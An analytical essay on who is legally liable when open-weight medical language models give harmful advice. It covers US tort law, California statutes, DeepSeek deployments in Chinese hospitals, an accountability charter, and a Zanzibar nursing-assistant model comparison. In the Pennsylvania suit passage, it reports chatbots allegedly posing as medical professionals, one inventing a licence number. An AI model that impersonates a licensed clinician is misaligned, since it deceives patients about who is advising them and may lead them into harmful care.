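American law generally holds a component's maker liable when the component is defective and causes the injury, or when the maker takes a substantial part in fitting a sound component into a finished product and the combination is dangerous. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to equipment makers in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012).

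The second situation rarely fits an open release, since a university that releases a model usually takes no part in designing the apps strangers build with it. A company that sends engineers to help a start-up tune the model and write its standing instructions would be much more exposed. Awkwardly, the releaser that helps most with safety also exposes itself most to liability. Google could probably reduce the risk by publishing the same guidance for everyone instead of advising on one product.

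Releasers of medical models face more legal risk when the fault lies in the weights themselves. If the weights reliably produce a daily methotrexate dose for arthritis instead of a weekly one, an app that passes on the answer has not created the fault. The maker of a general model has a better defence, since people can use it for thousands of purposes and the maker cannot design it for each one. A model trained specifically to answer medical questions has far fewer uses, and wrong medical answers are the obvious way for it to do harm.

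Other plaintiffs have sued parties other than the company that runs the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported a suit accusing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had shortened the safety tests. That claim depends on Microsoft's alleged part in the release decision, and the maker of a downloaded model would seldom have a part in a start-up's decision to release an app built on it. The maker also wouldn't ordinarily know enough to be liable for assisting the start-up's wrongdoing, unless it continued to help after someone had reported the app to it.

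### Warnings and reasonable care

Winters argues that OpenAI should have prominently warned him that GPT-4o could give wrong medical advice and told him not to substitute it for a doctor. OpenAI could show such a warning to every user, but whoever releases an open model can usually reach only the developers who read its model card.

In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning the business that buys from it, if it actually and reasonably relies on that business to warn others. A university that releases a model could argue that it relied in this way on a hospital with its own pharmacists. It would be harder to show reasonable reliance on an anonymous downloader, and a university that lets anyone download its model has chosen not to identify its users.

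A releaser's documentation might also affect its liability to patients who use somebody else's copy of the model. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the same court held that the maker of a brand-name drug could be liable for a poor warning label even when the patient had taken another company's generic version. The comparison with model cards is imperfect because federal law requires generic makers to copy the label, while no law requires a start-up to copy a model card. The comparison is closer if the licence requires the start-up to pass the card on.

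The patient must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. If the start-up never opened the model card, the university can argue that a better warning there would have made no difference.

Negligence is probably the most realistic claim against a university, since it does not depend on whether weights are a product or whether anyone paid for them. The mushroom case is also an obstacle to this claim, because the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, and Hugging Face is in a similar position because it stores files that other people upload. A university that chose the medical documents, generated the questions and trained the model had much more control over the contents, so a court could reasonably expect it to check them.

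The patient then has to prove that the model gave the advice and that the advice hurt her. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. DeVerna and colleagues add that when an open model runs on the user's own computer, only the user can see the conversations. A patient who had deleted her chats would have little of the model's advice to quote in a complaint, unlike Winters, who could quote GPT-4o at length.

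Defendants will also argue that patients ask poor questions. ArentFox Schiff cites an Oxford trial with more than 1,200 participants, in which chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details, but people who used the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time. A releaser could use the 94% figure to argue that its model works. A patient could reply that the trial shows why testing a model without real users is careless, and this is the better argument against anyone who offers the model to the public. A university that published the model for research could fairly say that the deployer should have run those tests.

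### Practising medicine without a licence

California forbids practising medicine without a certificate. Winters uses this rule to support a negligence claim. The court presumes the defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law and the breach caused the kind of injury the law exists to prevent, to a person it exists to protect. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

Winters also relies on a newer California law, AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system whose advertising or functions use words that imply a health care licence. It also bars wording that suggests a licensed human is giving the advice. Health care licensing boards can enforce it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded no opposition to the bill.

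Winters's claim under this law has two weaknesses. First, he fell ill in July 2025, almost six months before the law took effect, and courts do not usually apply new duties to earlier conduct. Second, the law prohibits posing as a licensed professional but does not prohibit giving medical advice. Winters argues that GPT-4o's confident tone and knowledge of his history implied a licence, but this stretches the law's wording. The dates are less of a problem in the Wan case, since the alleged tapering plan began on 16 January 2026. Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

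The older ban on practising medicine without a licence is hard to apply to someone who only releases a model's weights. A university that uploads a model has no patients and may never learn whether any patient uses it. A start-up that invites patients to ask the model about their medication is a more natural defendant, although a court would still have to accept that a company can practise medicine through software.

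AB 489 could also apply to the person who trained a model, because it names developers as well as deployers. A model trained on real doctors' replies might well introduce itself as a doctor, and whoever trained it would be the developer of that system. A name like DoctorGPT might break the law by itself. A releaser could avoid much of this risk by removing doctors' names and titles from the training data and testing whether the model claims to be a doctor.

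States can sue before any patient is injured. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as medical professionals, one of which made up a licence number. Cooley (2026) reports the company's reply that disclaimers in its chats tell users to treat everything as fiction and not to rely on the characters for professional advice. A state could also ask a court to stop a releaser from distributing such a model.

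### Speech, other people's content, later changes and free supply

A releaser might argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment covers the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can read them. Whether the model's answers are speech is a separate issue, and the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

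Even if a court accepts that both are speech, a releaser may still be liable. A doctor's advice is speech too, and the First Amendment does not stop patients from suing for malpractice. The free-speech defence should be strongest for a researcher who publishes weights for other researchers to study, and weakest for a company that offers a tool for setting doses.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a user's false post. It does not cover information that the service helped to create, and the company's model generates a chatbot's answers. ArentFox Schiff write that the *Garcia* ruling rejected a Section 230 defence, but the companies had based their motions on the First Amendment, so the ruling is weak authority on Section 230.

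Among those who handle an open model, Hugging Face has the best claim to this protection, because other people supply the files and model cards on its site. The university would struggle to call the weights someone else's content, because it created them. The start-up also has a weaker claim than Hugging Face, because it ran the model with its own instructions and showed the answer under its own name, though it might argue that the university's model provided the answer.

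German courts have similarly treated AI-generated text as the statement of the company that displays it. One court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements, although the summaries draw on other people's websites. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court held xAI responsible for a false claim that its chatbot, Grok, had posted about a campaign group. If a court applied this reasoning to medicine, the wrong dose would be the start-up's own statement. The reasoning would probably not apply to the university, because it displayed nothing to the patient.

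Later modification of the model is a better defence for releasers than free speech or Section 230. Winters states that GPT-4o reached him in the same condition as when it left OpenAI's control. A patient who used a start-up's app often could not say the same of the university's model, and the university would blame the start-up's changes.

Under California's standard jury instructions, this defence succeeds only if the change was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was the sole cause of the harm. A university that publishes weights so that others can fine-tune them can hardly call fine-tuning extraordinary. It can still win by showing that its own version gives the correct dose, so it needs to keep that version and its test results.

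Releasing a model for free may protect a university from strict liability, which is aimed at businesses. It protects a company less, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies strict liability to suppliers who give a product away to promote some other commercial activity. Google's release of MedGemma arguably fits that description if it brings customers to Google's cloud service. The rule therefore separates commercial from noncommercial suppliers much as the European exception for free software does, though judges in each state decide whether to adopt it.

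### Orders that a releaser could not carry out

Besides money, Winters asks the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when someone needs urgent care, make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment, and destroy GPT-4o. He also wants OpenAI to suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

OpenAI could do all of this, whether or not it should have to. A university that has released a model cannot recall or change the copies that others hold, and a judge is unlikely to order something impossible, so the main remedies would be damages and corrected documentation. Care before release is therefore more important for open models than for hosted ones.

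A blanket refusal would also be a bad rule for a medical model. It would prevent the daily methotrexate answer, but a nurse could no longer use the model to check a schedule against a drug label. An order to include the label's dosing interval in every answer about a high-risk drug would keep the model more useful, and the start-up could implement it in its own software.

### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

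Another California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so it covers those who release an open model as well as those who modify or deploy it.

AB 316 still allows other defences. A releaser can argue that its model did not cause the injury, that the releaser could not have foreseen the injury, or that someone else in the chain was at fault. The last of these is the main argument for releasers of open models, so they hardly need the one that AB 316 removes.

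Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that substantially changed a system would also be liable as a developer. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

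Its definition of a developer does not depend on selling anything, so it would apparently cover a university that gives weights away. Two of the hardest questions under state law are whether a model is a product and whether it matters that the model was supplied free, and this would settle both in the patient's favour. It might also lead universities to stop publishing medical models. An exception for non-commercial releases, like the one in the European directive, would reduce that risk but leave some injured patients with nobody to sue.

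### The methotrexate example in California

Suppose the patient in the methotrexate example lives in California. The table gives a rough estimate of her prospects against each organisation that worked on the model, assuming that the university's training introduced the daily dose.

| Claim | Start-up | University | Maker of the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Good, if the app counts as a product | Doubtful, because it gave the weights away for research | Poor, since its model did not contain the error |
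| Failure to warn | Good | Depends on the model card, and on whether the start-up would have heeded it | Poor |
| Negligence | Good | Fair, if a simple search of its data would have found the error | Poor |
| Unlicensed practice | Possible | Poor, unless the model calls itself a doctor | Poor |

The start-up is the obvious defendant because it offered the app to patients and could have had a pharmacist check the answers. It will argue that the patient had instructions on the pharmacy label to take the tablets once a week, and a jury could reduce her damages for ignoring the label. The clinic's liability would depend mainly on the rules for medical negligence.

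If the start-up has no money, the university could owe much of the damages even if its share of the fault is small. In a California negligence case, each defendant at fault can owe all of the patient's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $300,000 for economic losses and $500,000 for pain and suffering, and put 10% of the fault on the university, the university could have to pay $300,000 plus $50,000, or $350,000 of the $800,000 total.

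She may have trouble bringing the university to court. State universities often have some immunity from lawsuits. A foreign one such as EPFL could argue that a California court does not gain power over it just because someone in California downloaded its model.

The patient who runs the university's model on her laptop has one advantage because she downloaded the file directly. She can say, as Winters does, that it reached her unchanged, and the university cannot blame a start-up. But she probably cannot use strict liability against a university that released the model for research, and she may have clicked past a warning that it was not for clinical use. She would have to persuade a jury that the university should have searched its training data for methotrexate, and that a search would have led it to correct the dose.

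## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals: the duties of those who run a downloaded model

When a hospital downloads a model and runs it for its own doctors and patients, anyone injured as a result at least knows to approach the hospital first. Chinese hospitals began doing this widely in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence, which gives no warranty, so the licence gives a hospital no claim against DeepSeek if R1 suggests a dangerous dose.

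### How the hospitals installed it

The number of hospitals using DeepSeek's models grew quickly. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, counted nearly 90 in the top grade of China's three-grade system. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals were using the models by early March. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, report that more than 830 had installed them on their own premises by June, 445 of them in the top grade.

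*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best account of what hospitals did with DeepSeek. The team searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments at 48 of them. Hospitals intended 35 of these to help with diagnosis, 29 to help write clinical documents, 28 to arrange appointments and 23 to recommend treatment or medicines. The first dated from 10 February 2025, and 36 more followed within a month. The team also found 27 studies of DeepSeek's performance on clinical cases, only two of which had appeared before April.

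Privacy was a large part of DeepSeek's appeal to hospitals. Chang, Xu and Wei, doctors at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, list data privacy and cost among the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals (*The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, 2025). A free model running on the hospital's own servers reduces both.

Hospitals that download DeepSeek still have to pay for hardware to run it. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 needs hardware costing at least two million yuan (about $280,000) a year. A 32-billion-parameter version needs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. Of ten hospitals outside China's top 20, two ran the full model and eight ran versions with 70 or 32 billion parameters.

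DeepSeek produced these smaller versions by fine-tuning other companies' models on answers that R1 had generated. The 32-billion version started as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the 70-billion version as Meta's Llama 3.3, so Meta's licence still applies to the latter. The 7-billion version, the cheapest in the estimates, started as a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A hospital that announces it has adopted DeepSeek may therefore be running a model that Alibaba or Meta originally trained. In 32 of the 58 deployments, the hospital did not disclose which version it used.

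### What the hospitals checked

Hospitals reported assessing the model before use for only 21 of the 58 deployments and gave results for 13. None explained how it had tested the model. The hospitals reported that 85% to 95% of the model's treatment recommendations were accurate, compared with 64% to 87% in the published studies. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the studies were small, with a median of 21 test cases, and none tested a hospital's own version. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that some hospitals may have run tests without publishing them.

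Thirteen of the 27 studies reported inappropriate recommendations, but only one of the 58 hospital disclosures mentioned them as a risk. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals were under pressure not to look technologically backward.

Some Chinese doctors objected early. Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and colleagues warned in the medical journal JAMA that DeepSeek's plausible but wrong answers could cause "substantial clinical risk", The Star reports. Some clinicians might trust it too readily, and careful ones would have to check its answers under time pressure. The team also pointed out that running the model on site shifts responsibility for security to individual hospitals, many of which lack adequate defences.

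Doctors do not necessarily use a model that their hospital has installed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. They found that 43.3% worked where DeepSeek was in place, but 80.4% of all respondents had never used it to write clinical documents. The team recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not represent Chinese doctors in general, and the usage figure covers paperwork rather than diagnosis. Still, daily use seems to be much less common than hospitals' announcements suggest.

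In November 2025 five national authorities set a goal of making AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment nearly universal in community and village clinics by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). These clinics are less able to test a model than any of the hospitals Jiang and colleagues examined.

### Who answers under Chinese rules

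China's main rules on generated content are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They make the provider of a service responsible for the content the service generates. The provider must take steps to make answers more accurate, set up a convenient channel for complaints, publish how long a reply will take, and deal with the complaints.

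The provider is whoever uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in China. DeepSeek is the provider of its own chatbot. Publishing weights fits the definition poorly, so DeepSeek is probably not the provider of every service others build with them.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the measures focus on technology companies and do too little about hospitals. This criticism is fair for tools that only doctors use, because the measures exempt organisations that do not offer their AI to the public. But a hospital that puts a DeepSeek chatbot on its WeChat account for patients seems to offer a public service. It would then have to provide a complaint channel, though the measures would not require it to tell DeepSeek if the chatbot gave a wrong dose.

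The rules on medical practice are stricter. National rules from 2022 forbid AI software from replacing doctors in online consultations or generating prescriptions automatically. In February 2025, Hunan province's medical insurance bureau repeated the ban on AI prescriptions for pharmacies in its scheme. Wang and Zhou advise hospitals with their own DeepSeek to follow this ban too. They add that under current Chinese rules an AI diagnosis is only a reference, and a qualified doctor must make the final diagnosis.

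Under Chinese guidance from 2021, AI software is a medical device if it processes data from medical devices, such as scans or heart traces, for a medical purpose. Software that works only from a patient's description of symptoms, or from the written conclusions of a report, is not a medical device. Because of this gap, a chatbot that answers typed questions about medicines may need no approval as a device, even if the answers are about dangerous drugs.

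China's Civil Code requires a hospital to compensate an injured patient if the hospital or its staff were at fault, judged by the medical standards of the time. The hospital can recover the money from a doctor who was grossly negligent. A patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital without proving fault. Wang and Zhou conclude that a misdiagnosis involving a hospital's own copy of DeepSeek is more likely to lead to a claim for negligent treatment than one for a defective product. The Hangzhou Internet Court has since given their view some support. In a case reported in January 2026, it treated a general chatbot as a service, whose provider is liable only if at fault, and rejected a user's claim over a wrong answer about a university.

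Wang and Zhou found no Chinese judgment about an injury from medical AI. They use a fabricated story, widely shared in March 2025, as a hypothetical case. It described a trial in Beijing over an AI misdiagnosis, with a claim for three million yuan. In the story, doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing each AI report, which Wang and Zhou think could count as a failure of care. They would let a doctor reject the AI's advice if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support the decision, but they think a doctor who ignores a better treatment the AI suggested could also be at fault.

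| Chinese rule | Hospital and its doctors | Releaser of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Bound if patients or the public use the service | Bound for its own hosted service; probably not for other people's |
| Online consultation rules (2022) | Bound: no AI prescriptions, no AI in place of the doctor | Not bound |
| Civil Code, negligent treatment | The hospital pays if it or its staff were at fault | Not covered |
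| Civil Code, defective medical products | The hospital may have to pay first and recover from the manufacturer | Liable only if a court treats the weights as a medical product and the releaser as its manufacturer |

In June 2026, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards asked for comments on a draft guide that would set out hospitals' duties in more detail, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Doctors would have to review and confirm every AI diagnosis and treatment plan, and patients could refuse AI-assisted care.

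### The American doctor and hospital

American courts hearing malpractice cases also look first at what the doctor did. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. When a doctor relied on software, courts generally compare the doctor's actions with what other specialists would have done.

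In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), doctors accepted a screening program's result that a young man with a family history of heart defects was normal. He died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software's developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to physicians. Whoever releases an open model would hope for the same treatment, but may have no agreement with the clinic beyond a standard licence.

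Mello and Guha found that patients struggle when they can show only that software gave a wrong answer, not what was wrong with its design. Patients also find it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted the software in their case, because models work better for some groups than for others. The methotrexate error would be easier to prove, because a doctor who prescribed the daily dose for arthritis would have ignored a boxed warning on the drug's label.

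Few later rulings concern a doctor's own use of AI, and the nearest involves an insurer. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let families pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract, because its policies said clinicians would decide what care to cover and the families alleged that an algorithm had decided instead. A hospital that tells patients a doctor reviews every AI answer should make sure a doctor does. The federal government has not settled liability either. It was among the open issues when the US health department asked for views on AI in clinical care, with a deadline of February 2026, according to Katten's *6 things healthcare leaders need to know about HHS’s new AI RFI*.

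American hospitals also have duties of their own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to keep its equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee patient care, and enforce proper rules. A court could apply the equipment duty to a language model without much difficulty. One of Mello and Guha's cases, *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, concerned a hospital accused of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. With a downloaded model, the hospital has to check for updates itself.

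### When there is no vendor

Mello and Guha mainly advise hospitals to use their bargaining power. A hospital buying AI can insist that the developer explain how it validated the model, carry insurance, and pay for errors in the output, while the hospital pays for misuse. This is good advice for a buyer, but a hospital that downloads free weights has nobody to bargain with, and if it downloads MedGemma, it promises to indemnify Google.

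DeepSeek gives even the users of its hosted service little protection. According to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026), under the service's terms, answers are for reference only and users are responsible for them. A hospital that runs the weights itself has not signed up to that service, but the MIT licence gives it no more protection.

A hospital can pay for some of the missing support. Lv and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Digital Health China Technologies, report that it worked with Sun Yat-sen University's First Affiliated Hospital on a model for dialysis patients. A contract with such a company could cover installation, updates and even responsibility for wrong answers. But the supplier may refuse to guarantee a model whose original training it did not control, or charge a great deal to do so. A hospital that modifies the weights may also be making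 its own medical device.

Without a supplier, the hospital must itself record exactly which file it installed, test that file, watch for faults that others have found, and decide when to replace it. Mello and Guha suggest judging each tool by how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to notice in time, how badly an error could hurt the patient, and how likely an injury is to lead to compensation. On these measures, a downloaded model is much better suited to summarising referral letters for a doctor than to telling patients how to take their tablets.

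### Telling patients

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to include a notice when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The notice must disclose the use of AI and explain how to reach a human. Providers can omit it if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives providers a reason to have someone check, though the law does not specify how carefully.

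Texas has two laws on the use of AI in health care. One, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. The other, from January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Unlike in California, a doctor's review does not remove the duty to tell the patient.

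These laws treat the patient fairly, but they would do little to help trace an error because none of them requires the clinic to name the model. A patient who learns that "AI" wrote her instructions still cannot warn the university that trained it. A clinic that knew the model's name and version could add them to the notice at almost no cost.

### The accountability charter

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. The WHO asks those who deploy a model to avoid settings for which it is unsuitable and to tell users about risks they should know of. It recommends that governments require independent audits of models used on a large scale and publish the audits. It also suggests that governments consider funds that compensate injured patients without proof of fault. Such a fund would help when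 the releaser is immune from liability and the clinic is bankrupt.

WHO guidance does not bind hospitals. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, propose that each hospital commit in writing before a model reaches patients. They want three conditions met first: evidence suited to the level of risk, human reviewers with enough time and authority to overrule the model, and a named person responsible for each foreseeable failure. Doing well on one condition would not excuse failing another.

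They have good reason to ask for more evidence. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Their charter has eight items, which they illustrate with an imaginary hospital chatbot that judges how urgently patients need care. The last column below covers what changes when the hospital has downloaded the model for free.

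| Charter item | In the triage chatbot | With a free download |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded use | Adults' symptoms only; no children, mental health crises or replacement of a clinician's assessment | The hospital must set the limits, since the model will answer anything |
| Risk tier, with reasons | High, because a wrong answer can delay care | No change |
| Validation evidence, renewed after any change of version | A silent trial on local patients, counting those judged less ill than they were | Easier in one way: the weights change only when the hospital changes them |
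| Named accountable parties | A safety officer at the vendor, the deputy medical director, the head of emergency services | Nobody fills the vendor's place |
| Human oversight and escalation | A clinician confirms each decision; managers check monthly whether staff still overrule the model | No change |
| Equity audit | Monthly error rates by age, sex and language | No change |
| Audit trail, incident reports and reviews | A log of every question, answer and override; an outside audit each quarter | The hospital holds the full log but may have nobody to send a fault to |
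| Conditions for suspension | Too many errors in two monthly reviews running, or one serious missed case | The hospital can stop its own copy, but not others |

The item on oversight is the most useful because it treats doctors' agreement with the model as something to monitor. If doctors accept 99% of the model's suggestions and spend ten seconds on each, the hospital should suspect that they have stopped checking. Most of the laws above require a review but include no check on whether anyone really does it.

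The fourth item is the charter's weakness for open models, because Mourão and Juliasse assume a vendor who will name a safety officer and give notice of changes. A university that publishes weights will not do this for every hospital that downloads them. The hospital could write "none" under that item and name one of its own staff to watch for known faults. The people approving the tool would then at least see the gap.

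Nobody has tried the charter yet. Mourão and Juliasse admit that they did not involve patients or frontline staff from poorer countries in writing it, and have not worked out its cost. They suggest that hospitals with little money start with only the intended and excluded uses, a risk tier and a named person. A second phase would add a defined way for staff to overrule the model and reports of one safety measure, and a third would add full logs and independent reviews.

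### Choosing the safer of two models in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) gives an example of careful model selection. Ren, at EPFL, developed an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android phone. It searches 87 guideline documents for relevant passages, then generates an answer with citations. Two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and the older Gemma 3n E4B, were small enough for the phone.

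Ren gave both models 312 patient cases written by nurses in Kenya. The results below come from the version of the instructions Ren finally chose.

| Measure | Gemma 4 E4B (chosen) | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an expert's key facts in the answer | 28% | 35% |
| Answers that avoided the question, for example with "see a doctor" | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% |
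| Dangerous answers | 1 | 11 |

Ren tried three sets of instructions, with which Gemma 4 gave 0, 1 and 0 dangerous answers and Gemma 3n gave 4, 11 and 15. One of Gemma 3n's answers recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom the drug can cause brain damage. Another gave about a tenth of the right penicillin dose for syphilis.

Gemma 3n was also more helpful than Gemma 4 and scored higher on HealthBench, so a clinic that chose by that score would have picked the more dangerous model. HealthBench also failed to detect the safety problem in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Ren chose Gemma 4 and rewrote its instructions, because it had avoided about a third of the questions under the original ones.

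Even so, the chosen model gave a potentially harmful answer to almost one question in six. The guideline passages did not help on average. Gemma 4 included 33% of the key facts without them and 28% with them. A citation under an answer gives a midwife a page to check, but it is not proof that the answer is better.

The assistant has had no field test and no real users. AI models did the scoring, and a second AI model classified most of the Gemma 3n answers scored as dangerous as real errors, and the only such answer from Gemma 4 as proper first aid. Ren acknowledges lacking the clinical expertise to confirm this. Ren also withdrew a version that worked in both Swahili and English because nobody had evaluated it in Swahili. That was responsible, although it makes the assistant less useful to some of its intended users.

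### Is the hospital really best placed?

The case for placing most of the responsibility on the hospital is strong. Google's argument for its MedGemma terms applies here too, because the hospital chooses the task and the patients and so can do most to reduce the risk. It also has the patients' records, employs people who can recognise a wrong dose, and can switch the system off immediately.

One objection is that this assumes the staff of a large hospital. Suppose a village clinic wants to test a model on 20 dangerous drugs and asks about each one 50 times. Someone then has to read 1,000 answers, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each. If the model gives the wrong schedule for one drug in 2% of its answers, there is still about a 36% chance that the error won't appear in any of the 50 answers about that drug. The clinic may also have no pharmacist to read the answers.

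Small clinics also tend to get weaker models, as with MedGemma 2. In a separate comparison without the guideline passages, Ren found harmful answers in about 16% of cases with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, which fits on a phone, and in 6% to 9% with models of 26 to 33 billion parameters, which need a server. A rule that simply makes the deployer responsible would therefore be hardest on clinics with the weakest models and the fewest staff.

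But excusing small clinics would leave their patients with less protection than patients at a city hospital. It would be better for a health ministry or a large hospital to test one exact version of a model, with fixed instructions, and publish the results for clinics to rely on. Mourão and Juliasse suggest something similar, with regional bodies sharing a charter template and an audit service. Ren has published the test questions and scoring software, so others could repeat the work. The clinic would then be responsible for using the tested version for the tested purpose, a duty that two nurses and a part-time doctor could meet.

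### The clinic in the methotrexate example

Unlike the start-up, the university and the maker of the general model, the clinic knows that it prescribed 15 mg once a week. It could have insisted that the start-up take the schedule from the patient's prescription, a safeguard that doesn't require testing the model.

Even the first phase of the charter might have led the clinic there, because someone would have had to write down what the app was for, and "explaining medicines, but never stating how often to take them" is an obvious limit. The patient would have a reasonable negligence claim if the clinic offered the app without asking how the start-up had tested it, or after ignoring an earlier complaint. The claim would be weaker if the clinic had asked sensible questions and the start-up had answered falsely.

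If the clinic had downloaded the university's model and built the chatbot itself, no start-up would share the blame or the cost. In California, AB 3030 would require the chatbot's unreviewed answers to carry a notice that AI wrote them and a way to reach a person. In China, the clinic would probably need a complaint channel as well. Neither requirement would correct the dose, but a telephone number beside the answer might have led her to call and ask whether "every day" was right.

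These duties don't protect the patient who runs the model on her own laptop, because no clinic gave it to her. Her doctor and pharmacist can still help by telling her clearly, when she gets the tablets, to take them only once a week.

Speed matters most in the clinic's plan. The invented patient reaches a dangerous total on her third day, but the charter's monthly review might not happen until weeks later. The clinic needs a staff member who will read a message of concern the day it arrives, compare it with the prescription, and have the authority to suspend the app before another patient asks it for advice.
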